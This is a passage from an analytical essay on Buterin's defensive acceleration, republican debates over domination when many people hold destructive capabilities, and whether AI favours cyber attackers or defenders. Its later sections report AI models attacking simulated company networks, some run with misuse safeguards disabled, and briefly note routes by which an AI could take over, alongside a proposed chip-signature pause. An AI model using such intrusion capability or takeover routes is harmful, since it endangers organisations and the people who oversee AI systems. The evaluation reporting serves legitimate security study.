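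Governments can also use defences to watch or censor their people. A network that looks for disease could record who was in a room, and a filter that blocks scams could block political opponents. Buterin proposes designing the tools so that their operators learn as little as possible. He relies partly on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing anything else. For example, a website could check that a visitor holds a valid passport and has not already registered, without learning the visitor's name. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, thousands of people's air testers share readings through such systems, and anyone can inspect the code.

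This is a better safeguard than a promise not to look, because it removes some of the operator's power to misuse the data. But it protects only information that passes through the system. The government can still refuse someone a passport, and publishing the code does not stop an official from adding an ordinary camera to the room.

### People who do not install the defences

Many people will not use a defence even if it is free and open to all, because they may not know it exists or have time to set it up. Buterin therefore wants protection to be the default. He argues that scam warnings should be built into every cryptocurrency wallet, or even every browser, so that people don't have to install them. Ventilation similarly protects everyone in a building, including people who have never thought about viruses. Some defences also work without everyone's cooperation. In Buterin's story about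 2042, the epidemic ends even though only 60 per cent of people follow the basic precautions.

Someone still has to set the default. A law that requires air filters in every school is compulsion, though much milder than a lockdown, and a browser company that decides which websites are scams can harm an honest business by mistake. The republican conditions apply here as well. The owner of a blocked website needs a way to contest the decision, and users need to be able to switch to a different scam filter.

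Buterin also suggests making people pay for harm that their unprotected equipment helps to cause. If an AI system took over a company's computers and used them in a catastrophic attack, the company would be liable. Suppose a clinic could secure its server for £10,000, and hackers would otherwise cost the clinic £4,000 and other people £50,000 on average. The clinic has no financial reason to secure the server if it bears only its own losses, but it has a strong one if it must also pay for other people's.

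Liability spreads defences without putting an official in charge of each computer, but it can also hinder diffusion. A small clinic afraid of being sued may move everything to a large cloud company, which can afford better security and better lawyers. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits can shut out people with little money.

It is less clear who would pay to develop the defences. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin leaves open what changes to the market would be needed. A company that cleans the air in a railway station cannot easily charge every passenger who avoids an infection. Openness makes this harder, because a company that gives away its vaccine design cannot charge rivals for copying it. Buterin concedes that the leading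 projects in most of his fields are proprietary.

His answer is to find better ways for many people to fund public goods together. In 2021 he gave away a large windfall of a joke cryptocurrency, and part of the money went to Balvi, a fund that supports work on airborne disease and requires the results to be open source. He thinks many basic biological defences would need at most $5 billion of government money and no authoritarian measures. If he is right, the sum is small for governments, which makes it more troubling that they showed so little interest so soon after Covid.

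### When time is short

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety, who thought AI might match human abilities within about three years and far exceed them three years later. That would leave too little time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. Buterin expects that laptops will probably be able to do what supercomputers could do five years earlier. If a dangerous capability spread over those five years from ten laboratories to ten million laptops, the number of holders would rise a millionfold. The product of *s* and *H* would then have to fall about sixteenfold every year to keep average harm constant, a rate of improvement that few public works have ever achieved.

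In reply, Buterin proposes combining defences with ways of buying time. If liability rules were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would apply to every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one army's computers while keeping a rival's running.

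This is central control, but it gives the controllers little power over any particular person. They could stop everyone or nobody, and they would have to stop themselves too if they used the same hardware. However, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign, and threatening to do so would give it considerable bargaining power. Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. They are useful only if people spend the extra time building defences that last.

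### If attack keeps the advantage

Bostrom supports differential technological development, but he thinks it cannot protect civilization if destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity, the stage at which people have nearly every capability technology can give them. If there is still no affordable defence against a cheap weapon at that stage, speeding up defensive research can reduce the danger for a while but cannot remove it.

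Buterin's answer depends on the field. He expects software to favour defence in the end, because developers can change a program as soon as someone finds a weakness. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that nobody can change the human body as easily. Buterin agreed that biology is less certain and expected sudden advances in both attack and defence. Much better air filtration would help defenders, but he asked how anyone would begin to defend against dangerous nanotechnology. He mentions copying human minds into computers and keeping backups as a complete solution, but this is far too speculative to reassure anyone now.

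Buterin also admitted in his first essay that the four kinds of defence did not yet deal with superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. He doubted that a balance among many such systems would last, since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He preferred to develop tools that work ever more closely with human minds, so that people would keep some control. In 2025 he argued that his defences would still matter, because an AI might try to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people.

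None of this refutes Bostrom, but his objection holds only if attack has the advantage at technological maturity, and nobody knows whether it will. Defensive acceleration can be worthwhile even if he is right, because police and inspectors do not have to prevent the attacks that defences stop or contain. Buterin adds that the central authority may itself be the danger. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Better defences would protect people from those forces as well as from lone attackers. But if a weapon with no defence against it spread widely, everyone would have neighbours who could destroy them at will.

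## Whether people who can all destroy one another are free

People who can all kill one another at will are at least equals. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are also free, and the answer affects how much spreading capabilities can achieve when nobody can block an attack.

### The Wild West

In *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines a case he calls Wild West. Everyone can kill anyone else, whoever shoots first almost certainly succeeds, and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing. MacRae points out in *Does domination require unequal power?* that arbitrary power and unequal power usually go together, but in Wild West everyone has arbitrary power over everyone else's life and nobody has more of it than anybody else. Wild West therefore contains a great deal of domination if domination is arbitrary power, but none if it is an unjust imbalance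 of power.

Ordinary usage gives the imbalance view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes imbalance in the basic idea of domination, because the word comes from the Latin for "master" and masters have almost complete control over their slaves. Schmidt rejects this view. He thinks people can dominate one another, because equal power does not guarantee that anyone's power is properly controlled. He has since said the same of prisoners with equal power over one another.

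His view looks more plausible if the people of Wild West get their guns one at a time. Suppose that only Owen has one. He can shoot Ruth with little difficulty or danger, so he dominates her. Then Ruth gets a gun too. Her gun can't stop a bullet, so if Owen shoots first, he is as likely to succeed as before. She can't retaliate once she is dead, and nobody will do it for her. Owen's power over her is therefore still unchecked, and she now has the same power over him. If he dominated her before, it is hard to see how gaining that power makes her free.

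Fear might make everybody behave well, but it also gives people a reason to shoot first. Republicans also object to good behaviour that rests on fear, as when a slave learns to read his master's moods, and in Wild West everyone has reason to flatter everyone. Fear is a stronger check on an attacker's power where the dead have friends who will find the killer, or where a state's missiles would survive a first strike, because the attacker then faces real danger. Mutual domination therefore comes in degrees, and two nuclear powers with secure arsenals dominate each other less than two gunmen in Wild West do.

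The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that exposure to power is the main complaint. He thinks slaves and members of low castes chiefly object to inferiority, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, nobody in Wild West subordinates anybody, because nobody ranks higher. Pettit replies in *Domination and Subordination* that a master or despot is above all someone with power over others. Their victims' low rank usually follows from that power, and the victims have most reason to complain about the power itself. He is willing to treat non-domination and non-subordination as separate ideals, each with its own attractions. Arming everyone in Wild West achieves only non-subordination. It abolishes rank, which is worth a good deal to people who have been at the bottom, but it leaves them exposed to other people's power.

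Schmidt concludes that institutions should sometimes reduce people's power instead of equalizing it, and he applies this to private guns. If the police took away both Ruth's and Owen's guns, the two would be just as equal, and it would be harder for either to kill the other. But the police would keep their own guns, so disarmament would make Ruth and Owen freer only if they and their fellow citizens controlled the police.

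### Guns in Monroe

The police in Monroe, North Carolina, were under no such control. In 1957 the town's Black residents asked to use the public swimming pool one or two days a week, because children had drowned in the local swimming holes. The Ku Klux Klan responded by driving in convoys through Black neighbourhoods. Albert Perry, vice-president of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received threats, and the branch's president, Robert F. Williams, organised an armed watch at Perry's house. In October the chief of police escorted a convoy towards the house. The guards opened fire and the Klansmen fled. The city council then banned the convoys.

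The guns mattered under Pettit's definition of domination because they made it dangerous for the Klansmen to attack. Before the watch, the Klansmen had faced little danger because the law would not touch them. Elsewhere in the South, Rebecca Wilson used a pistol against seven Klansmen who attacked her house, killing one and driving off the rest. When a sniper wounded the organiser of a voter registration march in 1966, an armed group called the Deacons for Defense and Justice guarded the route and the march went on. Charles Cobb, who worked for one of the main student civil rights groups, argues that the non-violent movement could not have won what it did without armed protection.

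This is a republican case for giving weapons to the weaker side. It doesn't contradict Schmidt, because nobody was offering to disarm the Klan. Where guns are common and the police side with the attackers, people may have good reason both to arm themselves and to want laws that make guns rarer. Safety training, gun registers and bans on high-capacity magazines would not have stopped Williams from guarding a house. Armed defence was also dangerous. Luther Durrett tried to save his cousin from a lynch mob, and the mob lynched him as well. A guard at Martin Luther King's home nearly shot a delivery boy.

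The guns worked in Monroe because the Klansmen had to come to the house, could be recognised there and wanted to get home alive. A virus in Williams's refrigerator would not have helped Perry, because Williams couldn't have aimed it at the convoy and it might have infected the neighbours he was trying to protect first.

Americans more often defend private guns as a way for the people to resist a tyrannical government. The evidence for this is weaker. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that between 1900 and 2006, non-violent movements to change a regime succeeded well over twice as often as violent ones. An armed minority can also coerce a government that isn't tyrannical. If one American in 20,000 joined a campaign of assassination, an elected government might well give in to the more than 15,000 attackers, who would then have power over all the voters whose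 decisions they had overturned. One person with a mass-harm capability might be able to do the same.

### Three masters and a slave

Pettit relies on the state to protect citizens from one another, and on the citizens to stop the state from becoming their master. He wants them to be able to rise against it if necessary, though not necessarily with guns. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this arrangement defeats its own purpose, because a people strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to do what it likes to any one citizen.

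Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere with him alone, but any two can together. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. Each of those two plainly dominates the slave, because either could change his mind and join in. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

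He gives a more realistic example from rural India, where upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, for using a shared well. Suppose a strong young Dalit with a knife can fight off any single attacker, and everyone in his village has sincerely come to reject caste. He draws his water without thinking of danger. But only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and Pettit holds that a master's change of heart does not free a slave. If the villagers still dominate this man, Simpson argues, then almost everyone is unfree, including kings and presidents, because anyone who lives in society has neighbours who could gang up on them.

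In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply that people who might become able to act together do not yet have that ability. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two of the many residents along her route could overpower her. But even if two of them would like to, they cannot do it together unless each knows what the other wants and both can see a plan, such as a place to wait for her. Finding out is risky, since most people would be appalled at the suggestion. Unless they overcome these obstacles, the pair have no power over the runner, and she has no reason to be nice to every resident in case two of them find each other.

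The obstacles are not always there. Lovett and Pettit also describe a Black man or woman entering a café full of white customers in the early twentieth-century American South. All the customers know that if one of them orders the visitor out, the others will support the order. They can act together whenever they want to, so they dominate the visitor even if none of them does anything.

Their answer to Simpson's dilemma follows from this contrast. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against a government that has broken the constitution can expect others to support them, and civic groups can organise the resistance. Someone who called for an attack on a random neighbour could expect the same people to oppose him. Citizens can therefore have collective power over their government without having that power over each individual.

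Pettit draws the distinction more generally in his reply to Kolodny. Kolodny argues that republicans must regard domination as inescapable, because you would suffer if every other person and organisation turned against you. Pettit answers that its being possible *that* a hostile group will form differs from its being possible *for* an existing person or group to interfere with you. He thinks you should worry about a hostile group forming only as much as it is likely, but that if someone already has power over you, you have a further complaint, however unlikely they are to use it.

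This is convincing for the runner but less so for the slave. Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters might find it very easy to reach an understanding, and that the slave could then have good reason to fear and defer to them. Yet they say that the masters do not dominate him until they are able to act together. If he has to flatter all three every day, this distinction may make little difference to him. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom may be possible, but that its standard of protection is too vague to settle the matter. Simpson concludes instead that laws and institutions alone can never make anyone free, and that we also have to rely on other people's civic virtue, meaning roughly their willingness to leave us alone when they could do otherwise.

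### A weapon that needs no accomplice

Lovett and Pettit's defence works because attackers often need one another. A would-be mugger who can't overpower the runner alone has to look for a partner, which may expose him. Simpson quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others. With a virus, one person plotting in secret can kill millions. He doesn't need to recruit or tell anyone, so he already has the power that two people by the park would have to join forces to get. His neighbours' disapproval doesn't hinder him, even if they are as decent as the villagers at the well.

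Sharing power over a government among many people is very different from giving each of them all of it. A general strike can bring down a government only if a great many people join it, so nobody can use that power on a whim. If every citizen had a deadly virus, the people could threaten a tyrant, but any one of them could also destroy a good government and everyone it governs.

Simpson mentions a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same time. Suppose each official independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of being willing to launch for no good reason. If all three must turn their keys, the chance of such a launch is one in a million per year. If each has a separate launcher, it is about 3 per cent. A single official with a launcher would pose a 1 per cent risk, so adding two more makes everyone safer if all three must agree, but less safe if each can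 launch alone.

It also matters when someone becomes a holder. Pettit thinks people have power only if they know about it, because they can't choose to use something they are unaware of. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, everyone had glass, metal and a battery from the start, but nobody could threaten anyone with them until somebody discovered what they did. If a newspaper then printed the method, every reader with the materials would gain power over the rest of the city before building anything. But on Pettit's distinction, a biologist who would need three more years of training to make a virus does not dominate people yet, though she might come to. Having power is hard to distinguish from being able to acquire it when a technique is getting easier every year, much as it was with the three masters.

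### The nihilist and the extortionist

People who can destroy others differ in what they want. Suppose an extortionist threatens to release a virus unless a government frees his friends from prison. Pettit counts a credible threat as interference, and this one gives the extortionist some control over what other people do. Few philosophers would hesitate to call that domination. Now suppose a nihilist has the same virus and wants everybody dead. Nothing Ruth does will please or provoke him. She has good reason to fear him but no reason to flatter him, so he may seem more like an approaching asteroid than a master.

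A distinction of Pettit's might support that impression. As Schmidt reports it, Pettit thinks you are not dominated when your freedom depends on several other people's orthogonal preferences, meaning preferences about something else. For example, whether you can buy rye bread in a small town may depend on how many of your neighbours like it. Similarly, the nihilist wants the world to end and may never have heard of Ruth. Schmidt is somewhat sceptical that the distinction tracks domination perfectly, and the nihilist gives him some reason to be, because someone who means to kill everyone means to kill Ruth, whereas the neighbours who choose their bread have no intentions towards you.

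The nihilist could also use the same virus to make demands. He doesn't want to give orders, but republicans don't excuse the kindly master for lacking that desire, because they judge domination by what a person is able to do. If the nihilist can make a threat and hold back when people obey, he dominates them as the extortionist does, although he chooses to use his power differently. If he cannot bargain, for instance because he has already released the virus and can't call it back, he only endangers them.

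Laboratory accidents may involve domination even though nobody intends them, because somebody decides how much to spend on safety, and so how much risk the neighbours run. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that imposing a risk on people can dominate them even if no harm results. On that view, if a laboratory's director alone can decide to switch off the air filters, nearby residents have a complaint against her whether or not anything escapes.

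Some philosophers prefer to reserve the word "domination" for power that comes from lasting social structures, such as slavery or caste, and they explain why with the example of an armed mugger. If the mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates most people on the street, yet few of them feel that they have a master. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, he is already interfering with that person, so the case no longer involves unused power. Lovett and Pettit accept that a mugger can dominate someone he finds alone in a park at night, but only in that situation. The holder of a contagious virus is harder to dismiss as a passing danger, because his power lasts as long as he has the virus and people cannot escape it by going home.

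Adding more extortionists can weaken each one's hold over a government. Suppose a government faces one extortionist, who will not strike if it obeys and has a 50 per cent chance of striking if it refuses. It has a strong reason to obey. Now suppose there are ten, acting independently, whose demands conflict so that the government can satisfy only one. Obeying one of them reduces the chance of a strike only from 99.9 per cent to 99.8 per cent, so the government has almost nothing to gain by obeying anybody. Waltz expected something similar of nuclear blackmail once several countries had the weapons. Diffusion prevents any one holder from becoming a ruler here, but it does so by making disaster almost certain whatever the government decides.

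### Whether a very small chance still matters

Most people who hold such capabilities would never hurt anyone, and critics of republicanism think republicans give this too little weight. Suppose that Anna and Ben each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing Ruth this year. Anna could do it easily and safely, but the chance that she will want to is only one in a million. Ben is determined to try, but Ruth's walls and the police leave him only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Someone who cares only about Ruth's chance of survival will treat the two alike, but a republican will say that Anna dominates Ruth and that Ben hardly does.

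Lovett and Pettit deny that this means ignoring probability. No protection is perfect, so protecting someone always means raising her chance of escaping interference, whatever the other person wants. In the formula for the vulnerable world, *p* was the fraction of holders who would attack and *s* the chance that an attack succeeds. A low *s* reduces a holder's power over others, whereas a low *p* only makes holders less likely to use that power. Pettit accepts that *p* matters too, because people have more to worry about when hostility is more likely.

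This gives republicans a reason to care how a society reduces its risk. If better mental health care halved *p*, it would save as many lives on average as a vaccine that halved *s*. But the vaccine would also reduce what each holder can do to other people, making those people freer as well as safer. Defensive acceleration therefore has an advantage on republican grounds that does not show up in a count of expected deaths.

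Ruth can look most motorists in the eye, which is Pettit's test of freedom, even though any of them could swerve onto the pavement. A driver who did so would risk prison and death, and each driver can threaten only the people near the car.

A car can kill Ruth just as a virus can, but a motorist threatens her for only a few seconds, while a holder on another continent threatens her all the time. Suppose 10,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a virus that kills half of the world's population. Each adds only one chance in two million to Ruth's yearly risk of death, so she could look any one of them in the eye without much worry. Together they give her about one chance in 200 of being killed this way each year, and about a 22 per cent chance over fifty years.

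Pettit's test of looking people in the eye is awkward to apply here, because it concerns the relation between two people. Ruth has good reason to be afraid, but little reason to fear any particular holder. Pettit could answer that each of the 10,000 still has power over her, however unlikely that person is to harm her. That would be consistent, but then we cannot use the test to decide how much protection against a crowd of strangers is enough.

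### One holder, ten holders and everyone

One way to compare the competing accounts is to imagine an isolated town of 1,000 people where anyone who holds a certain virus can kill anyone else at will. Each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it each year.

| | One holder | Ten holders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of one person having unchecked power over another | 999 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
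| People over whom nobody has such power | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs with unequal power | 999 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Chance of a release within a year | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If domination is unchecked power, as Pettit and Schmidt think, each new holder of the virus adds to it. The original holder, who was the only free person in town, loses his freedom too. If domination requires an imbalance of power, it ends once everyone has the virus. But the number of unequal pairs rises until half the people have the virus, peaking at 250,000, so by this count partial diffusion is worse than either a single holder or complete equality.

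Counting pairs is too crude because it treats every relation as equally bad. A single holder can rule the town, because nobody can threaten him back and people stay alive by obeying him. Ten holders with rival demands may be unable to rule anyone. Someone who thinks living under one settled master is far worse than living among many dangerous neighbours can accept every figure in the table and still prefer ten holders to one. The single holder may also be more dangerous than the table assumes, if having no rivals makes him reckless. If his risk were 5 per cent and the total risk from ten holders were 1 per cent, the ten would be safer.

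Kolodny's theory is about inferiority, but it makes a single holder of the virus easier to accept than one might expect. He thinks subordination depends partly on how people regard and use their power, so a holder who refuses to use or endorse it, and to whom nobody submits, might subordinate nobody. He also thinks only individual people can be anyone's superior, so a public agency with the virus could not subordinate the townspeople, whatever its officials did. Pettit accepts that an agency cannot subordinate anyone, but he thinks neither limit applies to domination. In his view, a holder who renounces his power in words still has it, and an agency can dominate people as thoroughly as a person can.

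On Simpson's account, the townspeople's freedom depends on the self-restraint of those who could harm them. If a thousand people hold the virus instead of one, the townspeople have to rely on the character of all thousand, since a single failure is still enough to harm them. Spreading the virus therefore requires more civic virtue than any community has ever managed.

Equal access to the weapon therefore appeals mainly to those who think the wrong lies in rank or imbalance, and even they have to accept a 63 per cent chance of a release within a year. If everybody in the town instead had equal protection from a reliable vaccine, nobody could kill with the virus at will, and it would no longer matter much who had it. Without a vaccine, the townspeople could lock the virus in a safe that needs several keys and choose the keyholders by lot each year. No keyholder could then use it alone, and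 those without a key this year might have one next year. But this works only while the safe contains the only copy and nobody outside knows how to make another.

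## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders in computer security

Equal protection may be easiest to achieve in computer security, because a developer who fixes a program can send the fix to every user the same day. For this reason, Buterin expects software to favour defence in the end. But an AI system that finds flaws for developers can also find them for intruders. The outcome depends on whether developers or intruders gain more from such systems, and on whether the gains reach the people with the weakest defences.

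### A limited stock of flaws

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe give the main argument for optimism in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They consider what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in the same software. The attackers want zero days, flaws unknown to the program's developers and users. A program has a limited number of flaws, and when the developers find and repair one, attackers who had also found it can no longer use it.

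Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, with each searching at random. The number of zero days the attacker can expect to end up with is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The fraction (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days the attacker keeps |
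|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because fewer are left for the attacker to use. AI makes searching easier for both sides and so moves them down the table, which could make software less safe for a time before making it much safer.

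Some contests have no such turning point. Suppose one side fires missiles and the other fires the same number of interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile. On average, one missile gets through if each side fires ten, and a hundred get through if each fires a thousand. An interceptor stops at most one missile, whereas repairing a flaw in a program protects it against everyone who later tries to exploit that flaw.

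Figures from before today's AI tools suggest that defenders were near the top of the table. In the model, the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender has also found is *D* ÷ *N*. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives figures for this overlap from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris: 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature products. If both sides searched at random, defenders had found those same shares of all the flaws.

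AI may also increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. People search differently, but two people using the same AI model may well find the same flaws. If each side independently finds five flaws out of ten, the attacker has on average 2.5 that the defender missed, but none if both sides find the same five. Garfinkel and Dafoe think more overlap would favour the defender. This advantage depends on quick repairs, because an attacker who finds a flaw on Monday can use it until the developers repair it on Friday.

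### Why the flaws may not run out

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers keep changing their programs. Suppose they add ten flaws at the start of each month and, by the end of the month, repair 90 per cent of all the flaws present. The number of flaws at the start of each month will settle at about eleven. If AI helps them write twice as much code of the same quality, the number will settle at about 22. Repairs can add flaws too, as any change to a program might. Buterin hopes developers will search their code before release, which would avoid much of this.

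The model also treats a flaw as gone once the defender has found it. In practice, developers have to write, test and publish a repair, called a patch, and then users have to install it. A published patch gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, so people who do not install it can be in more danger than before. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that publishing software and disclosing its flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that it helps less when repairs are difficult to spread.

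Some systems never get a patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports the product. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably repair them, attackers will concentrate on that software, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*.

Even flawless software cannot stop an employee from giving a password to someone posing as a colleague, and the more employees a company has, the more likely it is that one of them will.

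The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) uses a model that is less favourable to defenders. An attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row to break into a network, and failing at any of them blocks that route. But there are many possible routes, and the defender has to think about all of them because the attacker needs only one.

Suppose an attacker can try 100 independent routes into a network, each with four steps, and has a 20 per cent chance of completing each step. Any one route works less than once in 600 tries, but the chance that at least one works is about 15 per cent. If AI raises the chance of completing each step to 40 per cent, the chance that at least one route works rises to about 93 per cent. A modest improvement at every step can therefore put a fairly safe network at high risk.

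Defenders can also benefit from this structure. If every route an attacker could take passes through one checkpoint, and the attacker gets only one try at it with a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of a break-in is at most 2 per cent, however good the attacker is at everything else. But the defender has to know the network well enough to be sure that no route goes around the checkpoint.

In both models, a single gap can be enough for an attacker. The models lead to different conclusions because Garfinkel and Dafoe's defenders can eventually close every gap. This is plausible for a single program whose developers check it thoroughly before release, but much less so for a company with thousands of employees, dozens of suppliers and some equipment it has lost track of. Healey (2021) argued in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers had held the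 advantage across the internet as a whole for decades, and that reversing it would take innovations that work on the same scale.

### Flaws that AI has found and repaired

The best-documented evidence that AI helps defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *SoK* (2026) describes the teams' systems, which used large language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source C and Java programs and had to work without human help. Seven of the 90 teams reached the final in August 2025, where the organisers had planted flaws in the programs so that they could score the results.

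The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 flaws, so they found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. DARPA now says they found 86 per cent and patched 68 per cent, which fits a total of 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. By these later figures, the teams found only 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier.

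The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These are stronger evidence because the organisers had not chosen them as suitable tests. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. The number is small, but the failure matters because a lot of older software, including much operating system code, is written in C.

A successful task cost about $152 on average, whereas companies that pay outsiders to report flaws may pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for each one. Writing a patch took 45 minutes on average, but installing patches can take much longer than writing them. If developers used to spend five days writing a patch and their customers another 30 days testing and installing it, writing it in 45 minutes only shortens the total from 35 days to just over 30.

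One of the tools later found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary of a post by OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software. The foundation has formed a group to host the tools and offer them cheaply to the maintainers of such projects, many of whom are volunteers. Buterin recommends this kind of diffusion, though the figure of 62 doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

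Defenders have also reported significant advances in finding flaws by using the frontier models of 2026, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. But the security writer behind the Shostack + Friends Blog thinks that finding flaws is speeding up very quickly, while fixing them is not.

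For example, if AI reports 100 genuine flaws a month and a project's maintainers can repair only 20, 960 will be unrepaired after a year. The maintainers can start with the most dangerous ones, but attackers with similar tools may find any of the others. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore holds only if repairs speed up along with the search for flaws.

### Simulated attacks

AISI tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on this range and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and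 it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six attempts out of ten, compared with three out of ten for the earlier version. The difference could be luck. If both versions had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, their scores would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also finished a second range in three attempts out of ten, and the earlier one had never finished it, so some of the improvement is probably real.

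AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete by itself 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 under the first estimate and about 94 under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

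These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer show where those models start to fail. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so the estimates understate what attackers with more money could do. Leaving out any one of the earlier models still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the overall direction does not depend on any single model.

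The Last Ones was weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI deliberately left no way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

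AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

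### What a network without defenders leaves untested

The Last Ones had no active defenders, so a model faced no consequences for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate warnings and respond. A model can pass such a test even if it would set off too many alarms to succeed against a company that responds to them.

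An attacker's speed matters more when a security team is watching for intruders. If the team has a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack that takes 42.6 hours has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing. The chance rises to about 20 per cent for an attack that takes 15.4 hours, and to about 57 per cent for one that takes 5.3 hours. Real teams vary, and a faster attack may be easier to notice, but the example shows how much a security team can lower an attack's chance of finishing and how a faster model could undo much of that protection.

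Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which Zero Energy differed from a real company. The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. One of Windows' standard protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details. The test therefore shows much more about what the models can do inside a network than about how they would get in.

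Both Astra models ran with their safeguards against misuse disabled. The public versions have these safeguards, so an ordinary criminal could not simply repeat the test, at least until models of similar ability become available without them.

Some of the differences made the test harder than real life. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Attackers could also get better results by spending more or by having a skilled person guide the model. But Haigh does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

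### Attacks on real organisations

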